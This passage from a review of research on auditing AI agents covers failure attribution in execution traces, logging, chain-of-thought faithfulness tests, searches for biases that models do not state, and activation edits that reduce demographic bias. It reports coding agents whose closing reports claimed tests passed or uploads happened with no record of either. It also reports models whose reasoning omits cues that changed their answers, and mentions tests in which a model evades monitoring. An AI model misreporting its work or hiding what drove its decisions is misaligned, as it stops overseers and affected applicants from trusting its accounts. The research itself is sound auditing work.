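| Strayed from the user's goal | 63% | 42% | 77% | 100% |
| Departed from its plan | 21% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| Failed to notice or recover from an error | 68% | 68% | 52% | 50% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% | 48% | 0% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% | 55% | 50% |

The main finding concerns errors in state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of facts such as which booking the customer wants to change. On the airline tasks, these errors were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs with these errors and 73.5% of runs without them. This is a difference of 36 percentage points, which Chaduvula and colleagues describe in relative terms as a 49% reduction in the probability of success.

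The airline results are inconsistent about how many runs failed. The percentages of flagged runs fit 19 failures and 31 successes (10 of 19 is 53%, and 6 of 31 is 19%), but the table of runs lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If the only mistake was counting three failed runs as successes, the true ratio for state tracking is between 2.1 and 5.5, depending on how many of those runs had the fault. The fault would still be more common in failed runs, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

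The sample is also small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for state tracking from the published counts. That would be significant for a single planned comparison but not after a standard correction for testing six faults.

On the web tasks, state tracking made no visible difference. Only two of the 33 runs succeeded, so the percentages for successful runs can only be 0, 50 or 100. The researchers call choosing the wrong tool a decisive failure on these tasks because it occurred in 15 failed runs and neither successful one. If the fault were unrelated to success, both successful runs would still avoid it about 29% of the time. The table of runs lists an accuracy of 17.39%, although two successes in 33 is 6%. Partial credit for incomplete answers might explain the difference.

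The researchers withheld each run's official result from GPT-5 so that the result would not influence the flags. But GPT-5 read the whole log, and an error message or an abandoned booking near the end could have revealed a failure. It judged each run once, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5's labels are partly subjective.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures, but their experiment doesn't test this directly. They reduced each airline run to its six flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that regression. The flags for straying from the goal, losing track of the state and using a tool incorrectly had the largest scores. The flags didn't record the order of events, so SHAP could not have identified the step where a run went wrong.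 A direct test would have applied attribution to the agent's own choice at each step.

Their argument is still sound for explanations that cover only a final output, since these leave out the steps before it. Flags based on the log can describe those steps, but they don't establish causes either. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs than in failed ones. The researchers suggest that these mistakes were minor and the agents recovered from them.

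## Execution records as explanations

Some questions about an agent's decision need no computed explanation, because someone can look up the answer in the execution trace. If a rejected candidate asks whether the agent read her file, the trace should show whether it did. This works only if the log is complete, and many logs omit the information the agent had when it acted.

### What a log should contain

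| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt version and list of tools | Test the same system that made the decision |
| The full input to each step, including retrieved text | Check what the agent knew when it acted |
| Tool names, arguments, results and error messages | Separate the agent's mistakes from a tool's |
| Changes to memory | Find out where a stored claim about a person came from |
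| Approvals and edits by people | Separate the agent's choices from the recruiter's |
| Random settings, where the vendor makes them available | Repeat the run |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much some of these records matter. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with the full input, output and tool results of each step. Another agent then searched each trace for the component and the step responsible for the failure, first with the whole record and then with parts of it removed:

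| What the log contained | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No task description, configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

An auditor looking for bias needs the agent's inputs. Without them, she can't tell whether the agent ignored a candidate's certificate or never received it.

Rerunning part of a trace can produce a different result if the random number generator's state wasn't saved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment at 24 points, restored it and compared what followed with the original run. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so the only randomness came from tools that sometimes failed. Runs restored from 9 of the 24 points differed from the original when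 tools failed 5% of the time, and runs from 20 points differed when tools failed 20% of the time. When they also saved the generator's state, which the saved files had left out, runs from all 24 points matched the original.

Comparing the restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they matched at every point, including the errors. An auditor therefore has to check a replay against the original run. Exact repetition may be impossible when the model runs on a vendor's computers, in which case she has to compare many runs instead.

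Zhu and colleagues also call for verifiable logging in critical settings, which would let an outsider check that nobody had altered the record.

### A six-line trace

The invented log below comes from the recruiting agent in the earlier example.

| Log entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief: find five accountants, certificate required | The agent's task | Whether the recruiter had other wishes |
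| 2. Search: "certified accountant", within 10 km of the office; 200 profiles returned | The search excluded anyone farther away | Why the agent chose 10 km |
| 3. Opened results 1 to 40; 14 files lack a certificate | The agent never read the other 160 files | Why it stopped at 40 |
| 4. Asked 12 of those 14 for proof; 11 sent it, candidate 17 did not reply | Candidates 21 and 30 received no request | Why it didn't ask them |
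| 5. Saved to memory: "Candidate 17 is not certified" | The note rests on a missing reply | Why the agent took silence to mean no |
| 6. Shortlisted candidates 3, 8, 21, 26 and 34; recruiter approved | Candidate 21 got through without proof | Why the agent preferred these five |

The order of the entries in the trace rules out some explanations. The agent wrote the note about candidate 17 before it drew up the shortlist, so the note could have affected the shortlist but not the reverse. The trace doesn't show that the note had any effect, because candidate 17 might have been left off anyway for having less experience.

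If candidate 17 is a woman and candidate 21 a man, the auditor has a reason to look further, but two people are too few to show bias. With thousands of traces, she could compare how often the agent waives proof for women and for men. She would have to replay the step at line 4 with the candidate's sex changed to find out whether it made the difference. The log might also contain the model's stated reasons for skipping candidate 21, but these may not be faithful to how it made the decision.

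### Comparing actions with evidence

Real traces can run to hundreds of thousands of words, so few people will check them line by line. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a method that turns a trace into a structured report and then into a short explanation for ordinary users:

1. A language model splits the agent's goal into separate requirements, such as "candidate 21 has a certificate".
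2. For each requirement $r$ at step $t$, it uses the agent's next action to judge whether the agent behaves as if $r$ is met. The result is $\beta_t(r)$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. It looks for internal evidence, meaning something the agent itself wrote, and external evidence, meaning something a tool or the environment returned. These give $\epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r)$ and $\epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r)$, also 1 or 0. Each 1 needs a pointer to a passage in the trace, and ordinary code rejects pointers that lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry.
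4. A fixed rule turns the three values into a label:

$$\gamma_t(r) = f\big(\beta_t(r),\ \epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r),\ \epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r)\big)$$

Four of the eight possible combinations count as mismatches:

| Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
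| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

In the invented trace, the certificate requirement for candidate 21 is ungrounded at line 6. If the agent had received candidate 30's certificate in an attachment and overlooked it, the label for candidate 30 would be "missed external evidence".

The method does not judge whether the agent's answer was correct. If candidate 8 sent a forged certificate, the requirement still has external evidence. The label for candidate 21 stays "ungrounded" even if he is certified, as the agent said.

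An auditor looking for bias should also be careful with requirements that have only internal evidence, which the method counts as consistent. If the agent had written that candidate 21 "must be certified, given his background", the mismatch would disappear, even though such a guess is one way a stereotype can enter a decision. The report labels these cases "self grounded", so the auditor can pick them out.

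Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from three agents that answered research questions. For 32 of the traces, a person built the structured report by hand as a reference. Each automatic report's score was the share of the reference's requirement entries that it reproduced without error. The method averaged 0.816, while a language model given the same trace, list of requirements and format averaged 0.061 when it wrote the report in one go. One wrong field made a whole entry wrong, so the score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of the details were false.

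The method did worst, at 0.644, on traces from an older collection that don't show tool calls explicitly. This fits the researchers' warning that the method can explain only what is in the logs.

Human raters were satisfied with 97% of the short explanations written from the method's reports, but with only 22% of those a language model wrote directly from the trace. A second language model rated the same explanations and approved 91% of the first group and 83% of the second. A deployer who relied on that model to check explanations would have accepted most of the ones the human raters found unsatisfactory. All the tasks were question answering, so it is unknown how well the method works on hiring or lending.

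### Whether the agent relied on permitted information

A trace can show that information was available to the agent, but not whether the agent relied on it. This matters when the agent can see information it is not allowed to use, such as an old note about a candidate from another vacancy. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether agents relied on such information, using 450 tasks in areas such as retail and travel. They specified which sources the agent could rely on for each decision, since a source may be acceptable for one decision but not another. In one of their examples, an outdated address has no bearing on whether an agent should send an email, but the agent could use it instead of the correct address when filling in the recipient.

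The main test added one statement to the agent's context and changed only its label, from a trusted current source to an untrusted external one. The statement supported either the correct action or a different one. Across five open-weight models, changing the label changed the agent's choice in 1.7% of cases when the statement supported the correct action and in 5.4% when it supported a different one.

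Some of these changes are improvements, because an agent should give less weight to an untrusted source. When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. Untrusted statements still influenced the models, which made errors in 6.7% of cases with no added statement and in 9.5% with an untrusted competing one. Without an explicit instruction about which sources to trust, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9%.

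The researchers also removed one piece of permitted evidence to check whether the agent would fall back on information it shouldn't use. In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, while an old preference said four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags. It chose four when the authorisation was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well. This pattern, where the agent goes wrong only while the forbidden information remains, occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. Nobody could have detected it from the original trace, where the agent chose the right number.

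The tasks deliberately mixed permitted and forbidden information, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed agents make such errors. People may also disagree about what is permitted. When outside annotators labelled a sample, their consensus matched the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time. The same design would suit a bias audit, with a candidate's age or previous salary as the forbidden information.

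### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, people usually want to know which step was responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), it has 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, both using GPT-4o. The task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. In TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, the task is to find every error in a trace. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that TRAIL has 148 traces with 841 errors, an average of nearly six per trace.

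Of the 2026 papers covered here, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on Who&When. Its method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly picked step 16. Using the model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model simply read the whole log and answered.

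Accuracy varies widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average length | Best exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22 steps | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 steps | 80.3% (on 300 text runs) |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 steps | 24.1% |

The runs in Who&When Pro are short, and their errors are artificial. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. This makes the cause certain, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. LongRCA Bench, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), uses natural failures, and half of its root causes lie at least 48 steps before the end. The first two figures in the table come from Deng and colleagues' method with GLM-5.2. The LongRCA Bench figure comes from another method and model, so its lower accuracy may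 have causes other than run length. None of the figures comes from the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which might do better.

People find the task hard too. Zhang and colleagues had 22 computer science students label the runs. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but a benchmark's official answer can still be one of several reasonable ones.

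Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the cause. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to catch it. LongRCA Bench attributes the failure to the step that introduced the error, while Chen and colleagues attribute it to the check, because the run could still have recovered until that point. Anyone assigning responsibility for a harmful decision would have to choose between these rules before reading any trace.

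Incomplete logs have also produced wrong labels. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When runs cannot be reliably diagnosed from their logs, which contain only outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a different fault in 26 of the benchmark's 58 hand-crafted runs. A content filter had rejected a request, the program crashed, and the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. In 25 of these runs, the benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent.

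Pakhomov and Nijkamp object more generally that someone who only reads a finished trace can't distinguish a cause from something that happened to occur in the same run. In one set of security tests they cite, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through replies from online services, but 84.6% of the test tasks used that route, so the high share of successful attacks doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. They argue that a claim about causes needs a replay in which only the suspected cause changes. When Chen and colleagues let their diagnostic agent rerun parts of a trace to test its hypotheses, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

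All of these methods start from a run that is already known to have failed. A recruiting agent that finds five good accountants has succeeded at its task, even if its search left out most of the women, so nobody would look for a decisive error in its trace.

### What people notice when they review a trace

Traces are long even when nothing goes wrong. *Atlas* (2026), a study of research agents, reports that a run lasted 84 minutes on average and left 170 items, such as retrieved papers and notes. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that step-by-step displays can discourage oversight because they contain too much to review.

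*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants used an agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

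The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The study tested the formats on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An orderly list of steps can therefore make people trust a result without helping them find mistakes in it.

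In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the matching parts of the trace and compared this with the original display:

| | Original display | Checklist with links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few participants, the differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported, though its margin of error only just excludes zero. The researchers suggest that rows of green ticks may have contributed to this rise, because the checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met.

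Many users read only the agent's closing report, not the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Any summary leaves things out, but claims that the log doesn't support are a more serious problem. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had run none. In another, it claimed to have uploaded changes, but the log contained no upload.

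The researchers could not say how common such claims are. They had a language model check claims against the logs, then reviewed 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of those claims, but the researchers accepted only 36%. The sample came from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so neither figure applies to reports in general.

They also conclude that reports drift towards the agent's original plan when its actions depart from that plan. Part of this result follows from how they measured drift: they scored whether the sequence of actions in a report fitted the plan better than it fitted the log. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, and a report can't fit the plan better than it fits the log. So only sessions that departed from the plan could score as drifting towards it.

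Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could flag any claim about a result if no action in the log checked it. If the recruiting agent reported that all five shortlisted accountants were certified, the recruiter would see a warning, because the log contains no proof of candidate 21's certification.

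## The agent's stated reasons and the model's internals

A trace often contains the model's own account of why it acted. The recruiting agent might write that candidate 21's long experience led it to shortlist him without proof of a certificate. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers call that text a chain of thought. Auditors would like to rely on it because reading it takes little effort and requires no access to the model's weights. But a model generates this text the way it generates any other output, so the text can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision.

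### Testing stated reasons with a planted cue

The usual test of faithfulness adds a step to a paired test:

1. The researcher asks the model a question and records the answer.
2. She asks again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. If the model switches to B, she counts the cue as having influenced it.
4. She checks whether the reasoning behind the new answer acknowledges the cue.

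$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model answers correctly when no cue suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to the wrong answer once the cue is added, that is hard to explain as the model's own mistake.

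Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found cues such as a suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

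Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. Much depended on the cue and on how Young scored the reasoning:

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
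|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Expected answer of an automated grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two scoring methods differ most on the cue that cites a professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether DeepSeek-R1 is 39% or 95% faithful, and recommends reporting a range of results from several scoring methods. Young's main figure for that model was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier 39%, perhaps because his cues were more explicit.

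An audit's findings also depend on which text the auditor can read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 influenced responses for keywords. In 55.4% of them, the cue appeared in the model's preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. A rejected applicant who received only the final answer would see no mention of the cue in either case. Some commercial vendors show even their customers only a summary of the preliminary reasoning.

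Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card, which says the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

### Searching for biases that models don't mention

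A planted cue like a leaked answer key is much more obvious than the cues that matter in hiring or lending. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for less obvious cues. It looks for "unverbalized biases", which are factors that consistently shift a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning. They call any such shift a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

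The search needs only black-box access and works as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the decisions on them, and proposes factors that might matter.
2. For each factor, a model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. Another model rejects factors whose versions differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors.
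3. The model under test gives its reasoning and a decision on ordinary applications. The search drops any factor that the reasoning already cites as a justification more than 30% of the time.
4. The model then decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and the sample doubles at each later stage. Whenever the two decisions differ, another model checks whether either response cites the factor. If more than 30% of these pairs do, the search drops the factor.
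5. A McNemar test checks whether the differing decisions consistently favour one version.

Testing many factors at several stages creates many opportunities for false alarms. The researchers first divide the 5% significance level by the number of factors tested, so with 100 factors each one has to reach $\alpha' = 0.0005$. They also make the threshold much stricter at the early stages. When the search has used a fraction $t_s$ of the available applications, the threshold is

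$$\alpha_s = 2\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right)$$

where $z_{\alpha'/2}$ is the usual cut-off for a two-sided test at level $\alpha'$. With 100 factors, a result halfway through the data has to be so extreme that chance would produce it about once in a million tests. The threshold relaxes to 0.0005 once all the data are in. The search also abandons factors that have little prospect of reaching significance, and in total it saves about a third of the model calls.

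Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models screened 1,336 pairings of CVs and job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows how many models favoured each factor without usually citing it, and by how many percentage points it raised the approval rate:

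| Factor favoured | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | none | 1 model, 3.7 | none |
| Good English | none | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | none |
| Formal tone | none | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | none |
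| Spanish language skills | 1 model, 4.0 | none | none |

The paper counts 52 biases with an average size of 3.4 points, but many come from testing the same thing in different ways. In hiring, for example, six of the factors concern gender, which some signal through pronouns and others through first names.

One pair of loan applications shows how a factor can affect a decision without appearing in the reasoning. In both, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When he was Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", suspected fraud and rejected the loan. When he was African American, it called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. It did not give ethnicity as a reason in either case. A single pair could differ by chance, but over 1,490 pairs, stating a minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6 percentage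 points, and the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where the decisions differed.

The published confidence intervals make the results look weaker than they are. A third of them include zero, although every bias passed the significance test. The intervals use the Agresti-Caffo method, which treats the paired versions as independent samples. For the ethnicity result, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points. The p-value implies that the decisions differed in about 150 pairs, so an interval that accounts for the pairing would be about half as wide.

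The 30% threshold is more of a problem. Suppose decisions differ in 10% of pairs, 6.7% favouring women and 3.3% favouring men. If noise is equally likely to favour either, it probably accounts for 6.6 points and gender for only 3.4. Even if the model cited gender in 80% of the cases where gender made the difference, that would be only 27% of all differing pairs, and the search would still label the bias unverbalized. The paper's main examples have much lower rates, from 1.7% to 12.4%, so this effect is unlikely to explain them.

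The researchers also instructed one model to be biased. The search found 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 it was told to state. However, the search can only find factors that the first model proposes, and it excludes openly stated biases by design. Grok had few unverbalized biases partly because it often discussed demographics, and in admissions it sometimes counted them in an applicant's favour. A short list of unverbalized biases therefore doesn't show that a model treats groups equally.

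### Why mentions and silence are both weak evidence

A model's reasoning can mention a factor that made no difference. Grok's reasoning on loans described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". An auditor can find out whether that is true only by changing the details and running the application again many times. Even if the reasoning lists an applicant's race as a reason to reject her, that doesn't prove race decided the outcome, since her low income might have led to rejection anyway.

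An agent's failure to mention race or gender is not reliable evidence that they had no effect on its decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often in this test, but its reasoning never acknowledged a demographic factor. Some of the 63 changes may have been due to noise rather than race or gender, but noise would not consistently favour the same groups.

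An agent's written reasoning can influence its decision and still leave out what shaped the reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide which log files to move, depending on which were locked. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with reasoning written for a version of the task in which the file's lock status was different, the agent's action followed the replacement. In the janitor's loan case, the suspicion of fraud may likewise have led to the rejection, while ethnicity affected whether the model became suspicious. An auditor who checked only whether the decision followed from the stated reasons would have found nothing wrong.

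### Finding and removing a group direction

An auditor with white-box access can examine what the model computes as well as what it writes. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. To find this direction, $u$, they separately average the activations for texts about women and texts about men, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1.

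The dot product $h \cdot u$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along that direction. To remove the direction, the researcher subtracts this part, which is the projection of $h$ onto $u$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 7) for women and (1, 3) for men. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). One candidate's file gives the activation (5, 5) under a woman's name and (2, 1) under a man's. The model shortlists anyone whose two numbers add up to more than 6, so it shortlists this candidate only under the woman's name.

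| | Woman's name | Man's name | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (5, 5) | (2, 1) | Shortlist the woman only |
| Position along $u$ | 7 | 2 | |
| After removing the projection | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | Reject both |
| After moving both to the midpoint | (4.1, 3.8) | (4.1, 3.8) | Shortlist both |

Removing the projection makes the two versions identical, but it also moves them far from the activations the model normally works with, and both candidates lose. The last row shows a gentler edit, which moves every activation to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' averages along $u$:

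$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $b$ is 5.5, halfway between 8 for women and 3 for men. In a real model, activations have thousands of numbers and a name doesn't change every file in exactly the same way, so the edit reduces the difference but doesn't always eliminate it. The auditor then repeats the paired test to see how much the gap in decisions has changed.

### Biases that appear in realistic settings

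Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint edit in a hiring experiment with real information technology CVs. They varied the candidate's race and gender and tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the race and gender gaps in interview rates close to zero.

The gaps returned when the researchers added details that an employer might include. Adding Meta's name, location and a description of its culture raised Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all settings, significant gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The bias remained after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, so those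 statements did not explain it.

Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding eliminated the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Stated reasoning is therefore awkward audit evidence, because asking for it can change the decisions being audited.

The researchers could edit only the four open-weight models. They found the race and gender directions in a separate set of synthetic texts, then applied the edit to every token in every layer. This typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. The edit also worked when the CV indicated race only through membership in the alumni network of a historically Black university such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The directions came from texts and cues different from those in the CVs, so they seem to capture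 something more general than a reaction to particular names.

The edit had modest side effects. It changed average acceptance rates in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points, so it did not equalise the groups by rejecting everyone. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers used the midpoint because removing the projection completely had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

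Such an edit may not work in every setting. Karvonen and Marks cite an experiment by Nguyen and Tan in which a related method removed about half of the racial bias in two small models but did not work well on prompts in a different format. Karvonen and Marks's own tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that employers use.

### Equal decisions, different internals

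A model can represent a candidate's race without acting on it. In the two-number example, suppose the model's decision depended only on $0.8 \times$ the first number minus $0.6 \times$ the second. The result would be 1 for both the woman's and the man's version. An auditor could still read gender perfectly from the activations, but gender would not affect the decision.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) looked for hidden racial differences in mortgage decisions. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of 1,500 applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of the same applications with Black-associated names. But the average difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions grew through most of the layers, then nearly disappeared in the last one.

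They then added this difference to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with white-associated names. Adding it at 40 times its normal size in certain middle layers turned almost all the approvals into denials. Subtracting it from the activations for approved applications with Black-associated names had little effect. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5, and the method did not produce reliable decisions in Llama 3.1.

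Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs is not enough. Their experiment shows that the difference between the model's activations for names of different races can affect decisions, but not that it does so at its normal strength, where approval rates were equal. The difference is normally about 1% of the size of an activation, and they multiplied it by 40, which is a very large change. Differences between names of the same race, used as a control, had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller to begin with, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of race from the effect of a larger change to the activations.

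*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) uses a better control for this problem, a random direction of the same length. If it changes as many decisions as the race direction does, the auditor has probably just disrupted the model. The paper also checks how often the edited model still gives an answer, since a model that stops answering can appear less biased.

Equal decisions can also hide small internal differences because a yes or no contains little information. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified an internal direction associated with expertise and showed that strengthening or weakening it changed hiring rates. Candidates' positions along this direction differed by race and gender, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. A small difference in perceived expertise might not affect decisions while most candidates are far from the cut-off, but might start to matter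 if the employer raises the cut-off.

Comparing models before and after further training can help explain where such differences come from. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined 29 models and 177 occupations. Demographic effects were small in models trained only to predict text and much larger in models also trained to follow instructions and human preferences. The latter favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates, and their internal representations had shifted in the same directions.

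This supports the suspicion that such training causes the preference for women and Black candidates, although a general attempt to protect disadvantaged groups would not explain the penalty for disability. However, Tripathy and Buckmann found that the version of Gemma without instruction training approved every mortgage, whatever the credit risk. A model that ignores the whole application will show no demographic gap, so a small gap before instruction training doesn't mean that the model was weighing applications fairly.

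### Looking for race in clinical models

Researchers have to choose the groups in advance to find a direction by comparing averages. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers try to work out what each feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also switch a feature off or strengthen it and observe the effect.

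In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied this method to two small Gemma 2 models reading hospital notes. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, but the researchers found a feature in each model that helped predict it. In pairs of one Black and one white patient, the feature was more active on the Black patient's notes 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. It responded to the words "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

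The researchers then strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features associated with white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason for the judgement. One referred to the patient's stress and medication instead.

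Switching the feature off reduced bias in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from clinical notes, switching off race features had almost no effect. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

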